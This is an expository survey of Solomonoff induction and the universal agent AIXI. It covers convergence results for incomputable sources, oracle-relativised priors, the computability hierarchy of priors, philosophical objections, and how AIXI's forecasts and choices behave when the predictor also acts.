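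Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their result to the old question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. In their example, a forecaster records each morning whether the sun has risen and also receives a bit from an unrelated black box. The forecaster's probability that the sun will fail to rise the next day still tends to zero. But for some black-box sequences, these daily probabilities of failure have an infinite sum, so the daily probabilities of a sunrise multiply to zero. In this sense, the forecaster expects the sun to fail eventually. Such sequences are incomputable and have probability zero under every computable measure.

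The question about partial rules still seems to be open. A partial rule may run forever instead of reporting that it abstains, so an algorithm cannot tell which contradiction of the rule comes first, and the proof fails. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane extended the theorem to rules that halt on every initial segment of the actual sequence but perhaps not elsewhere. They suspect that the theorem fails for partial rules in general. One such rule runs each program and waits for it to halt, and so predicts the ones in the sequence that records which programs halt.

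### A coin with an incomputable bias

Incomputable data can also be purely random. *Two questions about Solomonoff induction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a coin that lands on 1 with a probability p that no algorithm can compute, and asks whether M's forecast still converges to p.

One of the replies suggests using Laplace's rule, which after n tosses with k ones gives another 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these forecasts shows that a string of n tosses with k ones has probability

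L(x) = 1 / ((n + 1) · C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of such strings. L is a computable measure, so M dominates it. The true probability of x is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and dividing it by L(x) gives

(n + 1) × (the probability of exactly k ones in n tosses).

The second factor is typically of the order of 1/√n, so the ratio is of the order of √n. By dominance, M's expected logarithmic loss exceeds that of someone who knows p by at most about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. For Laplace's rule, the difference from the true distribution grows without limit, though very slowly, and is about 10 bits after a million tosses. The guess in the reply that this difference would be finite was therefore wrong.

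Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound of about ¼ ln n, plus a constant, on the expected sum of M's squared errors. Ignoring the constant, M makes on average at most about 350 errors larger than 0.1 in the first million tosses, and this limit rises by about 58 each time the number of tosses grows tenfold. So for every p, computable or not, the share of steps with a large error tends to zero. Since the bound keeps growing, it does not rule out large errors recurring for ever at increasingly rare steps.

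If a coin lands heads with probability p, the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture M converge to p with probability one for almost every p, computable or not. The proof compares M with Laplace's rule, whose measure L is the average of the coin-tossing measures over all biases between 0 and 1. L is computable, so by Solomonoff's theorem M's forecasts converge to Laplace's with L-probability one, and Laplace's converge to p by the law of large numbers. If M failed with positive probability for a set of biases of positive length, L would also give failure a positive probability. M can therefore fail with positive probability only for a set of biases of length zero. Nearly all numbers are incomputable, so M converges for nearly all incomputable biases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives an example, based on an incomputable real number, of an incomputable measure on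 which M converges.

The same argument works for any computable distribution over biases, not just the uniform one. An exceptional p must therefore be incomputable and atypical of every computable distribution. It seems to be an open question whether any such p exists.

Another reply to the post outlines a possible proof for every p. One way to encode n tosses is to write down an approximate bias q and then code the tosses as if q were the true bias. The best q minimises K(q) plus n times the relative entropy between coins with biases p and q, and it tends to p as n grows. Dominance shows that M's loss is no worse than this code's, up to a constant. To complete the proof, one would also have to rule out more complicated hypotheses that do just as well by fitting accidents in the data, which the reply does not do.

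### Fair tosses between an adversary's bits

The post's other question combines the two kinds of difficulty. The odd bits are fair coin tosses, and an adversary who sees only the bits so far chooses the even bits in an incomputable way. Does M's forecast for the odd bits converge to 1/2?

This is a special case of the question that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked about random patterns, where the rule gives probability 1/2 at odd positions and no forecast at even positions. Their proof for copied bits does not carry over, because it controls the forecasts only up to an unknown constant factor. That is enough to show that the ratio of the wrong bit's probability to the right bit's tends to zero, but not that the ratio of the two bits' probabilities tends to 1, as a fair toss requires.

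If the adversary follows a computable strategy, even a randomised one, the whole source is computable and M converges. The averaging argument for the coin's bias extends this convergence to almost every fixed sequence of even bits that such a strategy could produce, but an adversary can choose one of the exceptions.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes a related setting in which some hard bits spoil the forecasts of others. A time-limited predictor samples programs to forecast the output of a slow computation. Within the time limit, the bits at certain late positions look like tosses of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. Some early bits record whether one of these late bits differs from another hard bit. A program that has already guessed the early bit must guess a consistent value for the late bit, so the forecast for the late bit switches between 4/9 and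 5/9 and never settles at 1/3. This failure doesn't transfer directly to Solomonoff induction, which conditions on each bit before forecasting the next.

A stronger predictor can learn from data that no computable process generates. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a universal mixture ξ over programs that can consult an oracle about the behaviour of other programs with access to the same oracle. The important difference from M is that a program in the class can compute ξ's forecasts.

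This makes it possible to construct a hybrid hypothesis ν. Wherever the rule makes a forecast, ν uses it, and everywhere else ν copies ξ. Since ν belongs to the class, ξ dominates it. At the copied steps the two forecasts are identical and cancel out of the ratio ν/ξ, so the adversary's bits drop out of the calculation altogether. What remains is the usual proof applied to the steps that the rule covers, and it gives

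Σ E (error)² ≤ ½ ln 2 · (K(rule) + constant),

with the sum over those steps only. The rule for the fair coin takes only a few bits to describe, so the total is below a fixed constant whatever the adversary does.

The proof fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because a hybrid that copies M's limit-computable forecasts need not be lower semicomputable, so M need not dominate it. Kusum notes that the result does not resolve the original question, which remains open for M and M_norm.

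The theorem also covers rules that give only a range, such as "after a red sunset, the chance of rain is at least 70%". If the true probabilities always lie within the stated ranges, the distance between ξ's forecasts and those ranges tends to zero with probability one. Kosoy had earlier constructed a forecaster with a similar guarantee for a broader class of incomplete models, but it was not a Solomonoff mixture.

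Kusum proved a further property of ξ that holds on every individual sequence, whatever its source. It concerns the steps at which ξ gives a 1 a probability between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, with less weight on those near the ends of the range. If the total weight of these steps grows without limit, the weighted frequency of ones among them eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range. Otherwise a hypothesis that shifted ξ's forecasts slightly in the right direction would outperform ξ by an unlimited factor, which is impossible because ξ dominates that hypothesis. The proof again uses hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts, so it does not carry over to M.

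## What changes when the predictor is given an oracle?

A predictor could consult many oracles besides the reflective oracle that Kusum used. An *oracle* is an imagined device that answers every question of a certain kind, including questions that no algorithm can answer. The best-known example, the *halting oracle*, determines whether any given program ever stops. A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when every machine in it can consult the same oracle.

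Solomonoff's theorem relativises to any oracle A. Levin's way of listing the lower semicomputable semimeasures also works for machines that consult A. If we mix the entries of the new list with weights 2^(−K^A(ν)), where K^A measures the shortest program that may consult A, we get a prior M^A that dominates every semimeasure lower semicomputable with A. The convergence proof needs only dominance, so for every source μ that is computable with A,

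Σ E (M^A(0 | h) − μ(0 | h))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K^A(μ) + constant.

A program need not use the oracle, so M^A dominates M. Its total logarithmic loss on any sequence therefore exceeds M's by at most a constant, and can be much smaller. For example, a coin's bias, written in binary, could record which programs halt. With the halting oracle, a short program can compute the bias, so the expected total error stays below a fixed constant. For M without the oracle, the bound on this error from Laplace's rule grows like ¼ ln n.

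Every source is computable with some oracle, such as one that lists the source's probabilities. But no single oracle makes every source computable, because there are uncountably many sources and only countably many programs that can use the oracle.

### The halting sequence

The halting sequence takes all programs in order of length and has a 1 for each that halts and a 0 for each that runs for ever. No algorithm can compute it, but its initial segments are highly compressible. The first 2^20 bits, about a million, can be described by the exponent 20 and the number of ones. A decoder runs the first 2^20 programs in parallel until that many have halted. The rest never halt, so their bits are 0. The exponent takes about 9 bits in self-delimiting form and the count takes 21. In general, the first n bits of the sequence have a description of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant.

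M's logarithmic loss on the first million bits is therefore at most about 30 bits plus a constant. If we ignore the constant, M gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most about 200 times in the first million steps, and each doubling of the length raises this limit by about seven. The decoder's running time grows faster than any computable function of n, but M's probabilities don't depend on running time.

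M cannot do much better than this. The first n bits show which programs shorter than about log₂ n bits halt, so one could run the ones that halt and find a string that none of them prints. That string has a complexity of at least about log₂ n, and so do the n bits, because the string can be computed from them. When n is a power of two, M's loss can fall below the complexity of the n bits by at most about 2 log₂ log₂ n. The loss therefore grows in proportion to log n.

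With the halting oracle, a short program prints the whole sequence. The total loss of the corresponding prior, M^H, over the infinite future is then at most a constant.

### Convergence on individual sequences

The halting oracle also explains which random sequences plain M converges on. The explanation relies on the result in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a function is limit-computable exactly when an algorithm with the halting oracle can compute it to any desired precision.

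To see this, suppose that a series of estimates converges to the value we want. We can ask the oracle whether any estimate after the m-th differs from the m-th by more than 0.01. This is a halting question, because a program can search for such an estimate and stop when it finds one. We raise m until the answer is no, and the m-th estimate is then within 0.01 of the value. Conversely, suppose that a program consults the halting oracle. An ordinary algorithm can imitate it by running the program in each query for t steps and provisionally answering "never halts" if that program is still running. The original program makes only finitely many queries, so all the provisional answers are correct for large enough t.

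M's forecasts are limit-computable, so an algorithm with the halting oracle can compute them. By Solomonoff's theorem, M's total squared error along a sequence is at most some number B on average, so the sequences with a total above 2^k · B have probability at most 2^(−k). Milovanov notes that this doesn't give convergence on every μ-random sequence, because there may be no effective test that excludes the probability-zero set of exceptions. With the halting oracle, an algorithm can carry out such a test by adding up the errors step by step and rejecting the sequence at level k as soon as the running total passes 2^k · B. A sequence that is random relative to the halting oracle passes all tests of this kind, so its total error is finite and M's forecasts converge to μ's.

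Hutter and Muchnik's exponential bound on the Hellinger distances h_t gives a rate as well. Let d be the sequence's randomness deficiency with M^H in place of M. The quantity exp(½ Σ h_t) has an average of at most about 2^(K(μ)/2), and an algorithm with the oracle can approximate it from below. The betting argument that turns a bound on an average into a bound on a single sequence therefore gives

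Σ h_t ≤ (3K(μ) + 2d) ln 2 + constant.

For a 100-bit source and a deficiency d of 3 bits, the bound is about 212 plus the constant. The known bounds for predictors that converge on every μ-random sequence are exponential in d, but those predictors also converge on sequences that this result doesn't cover.

One of the excluded sequences is α, the leftmost random sequence from Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample. It is limit-computable, so a program with the halting oracle can print it, and it is not random relative to that oracle.

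The problem remains when the predictor also has the oracle. Hutter and Muchnik's construction relativises, so some version of M^H fails to converge on a sequence that is random relative to the halting oracle. Plain M converges on that sequence, by the argument above. So the stronger predictor can do worse on a particular random sequence, although its total loss is never much larger than M's.

### Putnam's argument at every level

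Putnam's diagonal argument rules out a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. According to Neth, Oakes published a similar result in statistics in 1985, and Dawid connected it with Putnam's in the same year.

Hutter and Muchnik give a version that quantifies the failure. Let ν be any computable semimeasure that gives every string a positive probability. At step t, an algorithm approximates ν's forecasts closely enough to find a symbol with probability at most ½(1 + 1/t²), and outputs it. The tolerance is necessary because an algorithm may be unable to tell whether a forecast is exactly ½. The product of the factors 1 + 1/t² is less than 4, so ν gives the first n symbols a probability below 4 · 2^(−n). But the sequence is computable, so some computable measure gives it probability 1, and ν does not dominate that measure.

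Putnam's argument fails against M because an algorithm that approximates M from below gives no bound on its error, so it cannot determine which symbol to output. This depends on M being a semimeasure and not a measure. If a lower semicomputable ν is a measure, its probabilities for all strings of length n sum to 1, so subtracting the lower bounds for the other strings from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of any one string. So ν is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

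With the halting oracle, the argument does work against M. It produces a sequence β that is computable with the oracle and on which M loses at least n − 2 bits in n steps. M loses at most about 30 bits, plus a constant, on the first million bits of the halting sequence, but nearly a million bits on the first million symbols of β. M^H loses only a constant on either sequence.

M^H is vulnerable in turn to an opponent who can solve the halting problem for machines that consult the halting oracle. Sterkenburg points out that the same problem recurs at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, in which each level adds a halting oracle for the machines of the level below. Reflective oracles avoid this regress because a predictor that uses one can belong to its own class of hypotheses.

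Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures and asked, for each pair, whether one class contains a member that dominates every member of the other. Four arguments are enough to settle all 49 questions. The table shows the main cases.

| Is there a... | ...that dominates all computable measures? | ...all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | ...all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
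| Computable semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes, M | Yes, M | No |
| Limit-computable measure | Yes, M_norm | Yes, M_norm | No |

The first row is Putnam's argument. The last column is the same argument with the halting oracle, because "computable with the halting oracle" means "limit-computable".

A limit-computable prior can dominate a larger class than the lower semicomputable semimeasures, but there is no largest class that such a prior can dominate. For any limit-computable prior, the diagonal argument gives a limit-computable measure that the prior does not dominate. The average of the prior and this measure is still limit-computable, and it dominates the new measure as well as everything the original prior dominated.

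Jürgen Schmidhuber described a natural larger class in his 2002 paper *Hierarchies of Generalized Kolmogorov Complexities and Nonenumerable Universal Measures*. His machines may revise their output, but only if each revision moves it later in dictionary order. Such a machine can print the halting sequence without an oracle by starting with all zeros and changing a 0 to a 1 whenever another program halts. It can also print α, because estimates of α only increase.

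Schmidhuber's class contains a universal element, which therefore loses only a constant on both sequences. One can no longer approximate from below the probability it assigns to a single string, only the combined probability of that string and all later strings of the same length in dictionary order. The universal element is still limit-computable, so it loses about one bit per step on some limit-computable sequence.

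### How computable are the different versions of M?

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) placed several versions of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy. They argue that an ideal model should at least be limit-computable, because no ordinary algorithm can approximate anything higher in the hierarchy. M and M_norm meet this standard, but the *measure mixture*, which is M without the contribution of programs that print only finitely many symbols, does not.

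| Prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M_norm | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Measure mixture | Approximable from above with the halting oracle | Limit-computable with the halting oracle |

No entry in the table can move to a lower level, although Leike and Hutter proved this for the measure mixture only on certain universal machines. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) starts from the same table to classify the agent AIXI.

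The measure mixture is harder because it depends on whether a program will keep printing forever. For example, a program that prints a 0 each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2 will print forever if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs. One query to the halting oracle can determine whether the program will print a millionth 0, but no finite number of such queries can confirm that it will print forever.

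To turn this into a proof, Leike and Hutter choose a family of yes-or-no questions of this form such that no limit-computable procedure can answer all of them. For question number n, a program prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then another zero each time it confirms one more case. They add these programs to a universal machine that otherwise treats zeros and ones symmetrically. Under the measure mixture, the string of n + 1 ones and a zero then has the same probability as the string with zeros and ones swapped if the answer is no, and 2^(−n−2) more if the answer is yes. If the measure mixture were limit-computable, a limit-computable procedure could answer every question in the family by comparing the two probabilities.

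A similar difficulty led Hutter and Muchnik to conjecture that D, their mixture of all computable measures, is not limit-computable. But the AI Alignment Forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* presents a mixture over the computable measures whose forecasts are limit-computable.

A variation on Hutter and Muchnik's predictor W shows how this is possible. It follows each entry in Levin's list only up to a length at which the running estimates of the entry's total probability are close enough to 1, rescales the entry, and uses fair coin tosses from there on. This length keeps growing if the entry is a measure. Otherwise it stops growing, leaving a finite table followed by coin tosses, which is also a computable measure. No entry has to be removed from the list, so the estimate for every string eventually settles.

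This does not refute the conjecture, because D gives the false candidates no weight, but it makes the conjecture less important for prediction. According to the post, the new mixture is a proper probability measure, converges on every μ-random sequence, and makes forecasts at the same level of the hierarchy as M's. The post suggests that this undermines the case for M as the canonical prior. That seems right for prediction alone, and it strengthens Sterkenburg's objection that semimeasures gain us little.

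### Can any formal prior capture all of induction?

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that no formal prior matches the induction we would endorse. Suppose that a prior gives weight to every hypothesis that some sufficiently strong formal language can express, and that an alien offers us a box that supposedly gives the truth value of any sentence in that language. By Alfred Tarski's theorem, such a language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, so it cannot describe what the box does. The prior therefore gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the box works, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Dai thinks that we would give the alien's claim a small but positive probability. A richer language can describe the box, but it has the same problem with a box for its own sentences.

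If, for example, the alien's box is a halting oracle and we ask it about every program in turn, its answers form the halting sequence. M's loss on that sequence grows without limit, so M gives the complete sequence probability zero. M^H gives it positive probability, but gives probability zero to the full sequence of answers from a box that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle.

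One of several replies below the post was that we only ever have finitely many observations, and M gives any finite set of them a positive probability. This reply is strong for a halting oracle. After a million correct answers, M has lost about 30 bits plus a constant, so its forecasts of the box's answers have been almost as good as those of someone who believed the alien from the start.

Another commenter observed that a computable strategy can use the box by predicting with certainty that any program the box labels endless will keep running, and using some other method for the rest. Since the box's answers are part of the data, M does not need a hypothesis that reproduces them. The theorem about selected bits supports this. Suppose the data alternate between the box's answers and later reports on whether a program is still running. The rule "a program labelled endless is still running"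 is computable and, if the box works, always right. M_norm therefore learns it, even though no algorithm could have produced the box's answers.

Dai's second argument is harder to answer in this way. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that no short phrase describes". For any prior P, one can describe a string as the first in dictionary order to which P gives less than some extremely small probability. This description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should have given the string a higher probability. Commenters objected that Solomonoff induction counts only descriptions from which a program can compute the string. Dai replied that we cannot be sure physics is computable, and that incomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds the string and shows it to us.

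The sequence β illustrates the same point for M. One can describe its first million symbols in a few dozen bits by referring to M, yet M gives them a probability of less than 2^(−999,997). A commenter answered that M does the best it can on such a sequence, because its forecasts approach 50%. This is correct for β. By construction, M's probability for the actual next symbol is never noticeably above ½, and it can't keep falling clearly below ½ because M dominates the fair coin.

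No computable predictor does much better than M on β, because dominance ensures that M's loss on any sequence exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant. In this sense, Solomonoff induction still works in an incomputable universe. Sterkenburg compares the idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which held that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. He objects that M is not computable, so it doesn't belong to the class of methods that this defence treats as possible. If we widen the class to include limit-computable predictors, M belongs to it but is no longer the best, because one of them predicts β perfectly.

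Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, questioned whether Dai's box is conceivable. If it answers every question about the universe that contains it, we can ask it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", and neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Dai responded that the box only needs to cover the sentences of one formal language, which can be simpler than the universe around it, as with a halting oracle. Yudkowsky then pointed out that for any set of formal languages, no language in the set can define truth for all of them, and he doubted that this counts against Solomonoff induction in particular.

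Dai agreed that the problem is wider than Solomonoff induction, but wanted either a method that gives every such box a positive probability or a principled reason for giving some of them zero. Tarski's theorem rules out such a method for any prior whose hypotheses all belong to a single formal language. The best available reason is the assumption that physics is computable, which would make zero the right probability for a working halting oracle. But that is an empirical claim, and if it is false, no evidence could correct a prior that gives the alternative zero probability.

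## What happens to the convergence theorem when the predictor also acts?

An agent can fail to learn a truth even if its prior gives that truth positive probability, because its actions determine which evidence it sees. Solomonoff's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the predictor only observes. When the predictor also acts, its forecasts still converge for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for the actions it could have taken.

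### Agents, environments and value

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment responds with a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, with a supervisor entering the rewards. The actions and percepts so far make up the history h.

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after each history. An *environment* ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept after a history and an action. Multiplying the environment's probabilities over t steps gives

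ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities under ν, from the actions, which are treated as given. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Multiplying the probability of the percepts by the policy π's probabilities for the actions gives ν^π(h), the probability that π and ν together produce the history h.

The agent tries to collect reward, but over an endless life the total may be infinite. The usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies the reward at step t by a weight γ_t from a sequence with a finite sum. The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for some γ below 1. The *value* of a policy is the expected weighted average of the rewards still to come, so it lies between 0 and 1.

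### AIXI's formula, piece by piece

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment μ and will live for m steps, without discounting. At the last step it should take the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it should consider each action, average over the possible percepts, and assume that it will make the best last move after each of them. Working backwards to step t gives the rule: choose the a_t that maximises

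Σ_{e_t} max_{a_(t+1)} Σ_{e_(t+1)} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · μ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m).

The order of the sums and maxima matters. Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups with equal probability, and the agent may look under one cup before choosing. If it maximises after seeing the result, it always finds the coin, but it would find the coin only half the time if it had to fix both actions in advance.

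The agent doesn't know μ, so we replace it with a universal mixture. We give a universal monotone machine U a random program on one tape and the agent's actions on another. The probability that it responds with the percepts e_1…e_m is

ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum runs over the programs q that respond to those actions with those percepts. As with M, we can also write ξ as a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable environments.

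Replacing μ with ξ gives AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI has no separate learning rule; a program drops out of the sum as soon as it outputs a percept that differs from the one the agent received. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the environment ξ.

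### Convergence on the agent's own path

Let the agent follow any policy π in a computable environment μ. The probability of a history under ξ and π contains the same factors π(a | h) as its probability under μ and π, so these factors cancel:

ξ^π(h) / μ^π(h) = ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) / μ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) ≥ w_μ,

where w_μ is the weight of μ in the mixture. This is dominance again, so the rest of Solomonoff's proof carries over. It gives the same bound on the expected sum of squared errors in the forecasts of any percept, where the expectation is now over histories that π and μ produce. In the words of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer account of AIXI, the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof.

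The policy doesn't need to be computable, because it cancels out of the ratio. The result therefore covers AIXI's own policy, which no algorithm can compute.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result from percepts to values. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the probabilities of all future events under ξ^π and μ^π converge to each other with probability one. A policy's values under the two differ by at most the largest difference in the probability of any event, so the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth. This is called *on-policy* convergence because it concerns only the histories that the agent's own policy produces.

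### Two doors

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors each day. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door gives a reward of either 1 every day or 0 every day, and the agent's prior assigns 5% probability to the first possibility. The agent discounts future rewards geometrically with γ = 0.9.

Always opening the left door has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the right door once, it has a 5% chance of collecting 1 every day from then on. Otherwise it gets nothing today and returns to the left door tomorrow, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, which is less than 0.5, so the agent opens the left door.

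The next day the agent faces the same choice. Both hypotheses about the right door predicted that the left door would pay 0.5, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 5% and 95%. The agent therefore chooses the left door again, and the probabilities never change. If the right door does pay, the agent's forecast for it is wrong by 0.95 forever.

This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the agent's forecasts for the left door are perfect and it correctly estimates the value of its own policy at 0.5. Convergence fails *off-policy*, for the histories that other behaviour would have produced, and one of those has a value of 1.

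A more patient agent would open the right door, since with γ = 0.99 the value of trying it rises to about 0.52. But for every γ below 1, the agent never opens it if the prior probability is low enough. With the full universal mixture, the probabilities need not stay exactly constant, because some programs link the two doors. Rewards from the left door can then change the forecast for the right one, but the forecast may not move towards the truth.

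Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that AIXI chooses by comparing forecasts for several actions but receives feedback on only one. Except in near-ties between actions, AIXI's choices would approach those of an agent that knows μ if the errors for untaken actions were at most a constant times the error for the action taken. Hutter calls such environments uniform and says that some relevant environments are not. The two-door example violates the condition, since the error is 0 for one door and 0.95 for the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls an old conjecture that AIXI would still converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but the conjecture is false for some priors.

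### Looking many steps ahead

To plan, AIXI needs forecasts for sequences of percepts as well as for the next one. Let D_t be the largest difference between the probabilities that μ^π and ξ^π give, after the history so far, to any event in the next n steps. By the chain rule, the relative entropy between the two n-step forecasts is a sum of n one-step terms. If we add up these sums over all starting times t, each one-step term appears at most n times. Pinsker's inequality then gives

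Σ E D_t² ≤ (n/2) · (K(μ) ln 2 + constant).

For a 100-bit environment and ten-step forecasts, the bound is about 347 plus a constant. The expected number of times that D_t exceeds 0.1 is therefore at most about 34,700, ten times the limit for one-step forecasts.

The bound is useless when n is infinite, but the forecasts still converge. The expected relative entropy between the two forecasts of the whole remaining future is the tail of a series with a finite sum, so it tends to zero.

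Not every good predictor has this property. After enough tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule predicts the next 100 very well. But no matter how many tosses it is given, it assigns probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 1/2, although the true probability is one.

Convergence over long horizons can be slow even for ξ. In an environment that shows a 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, the forecast probability that the run of 1s breaks at step t is at most of the order of 1/t for most t. But an agent that looks ahead from step t to step 2t has a power of two, 2^n, in its horizon. The probability of a break there is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because 2^n is about as simple as n. Since n is about log₂ t, the error shrinks no faster than the order of 1/(log₂ t)². Ignoring constants, this is about 1/400 after a million steps, compared with one in a million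 for a typical next step. Over an infinite horizon, as with the sunrise, the error shrinks more slowly than any computable rate.

Hutter expected convergence to be "reasonably" fast if the horizon grows slowly, and asked for a proof with a definite rate. The counting argument above gives part of the answer. If the horizon grows with the agent's age and reaches n_T at step T, each one-step term appears at most n_T times in the first T sums. So the expected sum of D_t² over these steps is at most (n_T/2)(K(μ) ln 2 + constant). With a horizon of log₂ t, a 100-bit environment and a million steps, the expected share of steps at which D_t exceeds 0.1 is at most about 7%, ignoring the constant. This share tends to zero whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. There is no computable guarantee of when the errors end, since none exists even for next-step prediction.

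The discount weights determine the agent's *effective horizon*, the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, however old the agent is. With weights of 1/t², the number of steps needed to reach 99% is about 99 times the agent's age. Hutter preferred the weights 2^(−K(t)), which make the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function, although he noted that people of age k usually plan no more than about k years ahead.

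An agent that doesn't discount future rewards at all can end up with no reward. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. A longer life justifies a longer period of work at the start, so an agent with an infinite life and no discounting keeps postponing its holiday forever, even if it knows the rules.

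*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a condition that excludes such cases. It replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function on histories and proves that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utility. Total holiday is not continuous, because working forever earns none, while a history that is identical for the first million days and then switches to rest earns a trillion days.

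### AIXI on a pure prediction task

In his 2009 list, Hutter asks whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's scheme does. Prediction becomes an interaction if the agent's action is a guess at the next bit of a hidden sequence, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. Guesses don't affect the sequence, so an agent that knows the source guesses the more probable bit at each step, as a predictor would.

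In AIXI, the mixture ξ gives probabilities to rewards after a guess, not to the hidden bits, so AIXI does not reduce to Solomonoff's scheme in the same way. If there is a hidden bit, exactly one of the two guesses earns the reward. But ξ also contains programs that reward both guesses or neither, so a failed guess of 1 need not raise the expected reward for guessing 0.

Hutter proved only a weak bound, for a computable sequence z and an agent that maximises just the next reward. The number of wrong guesses is at most

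constant · 2^(K(z)).

To see why, define the support for a guess as the probability ξ assigns to the history so far followed by a reward for that guess. One program contains z and compares each guess with the correct bit. Its output always matches the history, so the correct guess has support of at least some α of order 2^(−K(z)). The agent chooses the guess with the most support. If that guess is wrong, its support was also at least α, and since no reward follows, the probability of the history falls by at least α. This probability starts at no more than 1 and never rises, so the agent makes at most 1/α errors.

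In Solomonoff's scheme, a program cannot predict both 0 and 1 as the next bit. Each wrong guess therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability, so the predictor makes at most about 100 errors on a sequence whose shortest program is 100 bits long. The corresponding bound for AIXI is about 10^30.

When there are many possible answers and the only feedback is whether a guess was right, as with the hidden picture, an exponential number of errors can be unavoidable. With two possible answers, each wrong guess reveals the correct one, so that many errors can be avoided. Hutter believed that the true bound for AIXI was proportional to K(z), citing the formal similarity with Solomonoff's scheme and his own failure to find a sequence that caused more errors.

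Such a sequence exists if we may choose the universal machine to suit it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding a lower semicomputable environment to a universal mixture gives another universal mixture. Suppose we give an ordinary universal mixture a weight of one in two million and divide the rest equally among a million decoy environments. Decoy j gives a reward only for guessing 1 at step j. Let the hidden sequence be all zeros.

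At step j, decoy j gives a guess of 1 a weight of almost one in a million. Only the ordinary mixture supports a guess of 0, with a weight of at most one in two million. The agent therefore wrongly guesses 1 a million times in a row. Yet the sequence has a complexity of only about 21 bits plus a constant on this machine, so Solomonoff's scheme would make about 21 errors plus a constant.

The agent's forecasts for the guesses it makes are accurate at almost every step. At the first step, for example, it gives the guess of 1 only about a one-in-a-million chance of success. It mistakenly gives the guess of 0, which it never tries, an even lower chance.

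Therefore, no bound proportional to K(z) can hold with the same constants for every universal machine. Hutter's conjecture could still be true on any single machine, because its constant may depend on the machine, and this version of the question seems to be open. The decoys also rely on the agent's short horizon. An agent that planned further ahead would have more reason to test 0, because a guess that works once may keep working.

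### How incomputable is AIXI?

Hutter wrote in 2009 that AIXI's actions, like M's forecasts, are limit-computable. For a finite lifetime, the value of each action is a finite combination of sums and maxima, and the estimates of it converge. But if two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates may keep changing which one ranks higher, so the procedure may never settle on an action. The halting oracle doesn't remove this difficulty, because although it lets us compute both values to any number of digits, no number of digits can prove that they are equal.

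An infinite horizon creates another obstacle. AIXI's formula multiplies the reward at step t by the probability of all the percepts up to the horizon m. A program that produces percepts for only a thousand steps therefore contributes nothing once m exceeds a thousand, not even through its earlier rewards. As m goes to infinity, the value depends on which programs keep producing percepts forever. As with the measure mixture, the halting oracle cannot always determine which programs do.

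*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI in this standard form is not limit-computable. Finding an optimal policy is at least as hard as answering every "does it go on forever" question. AIXI is therefore strictly harder to compute than the forecasts of M and M_norm.

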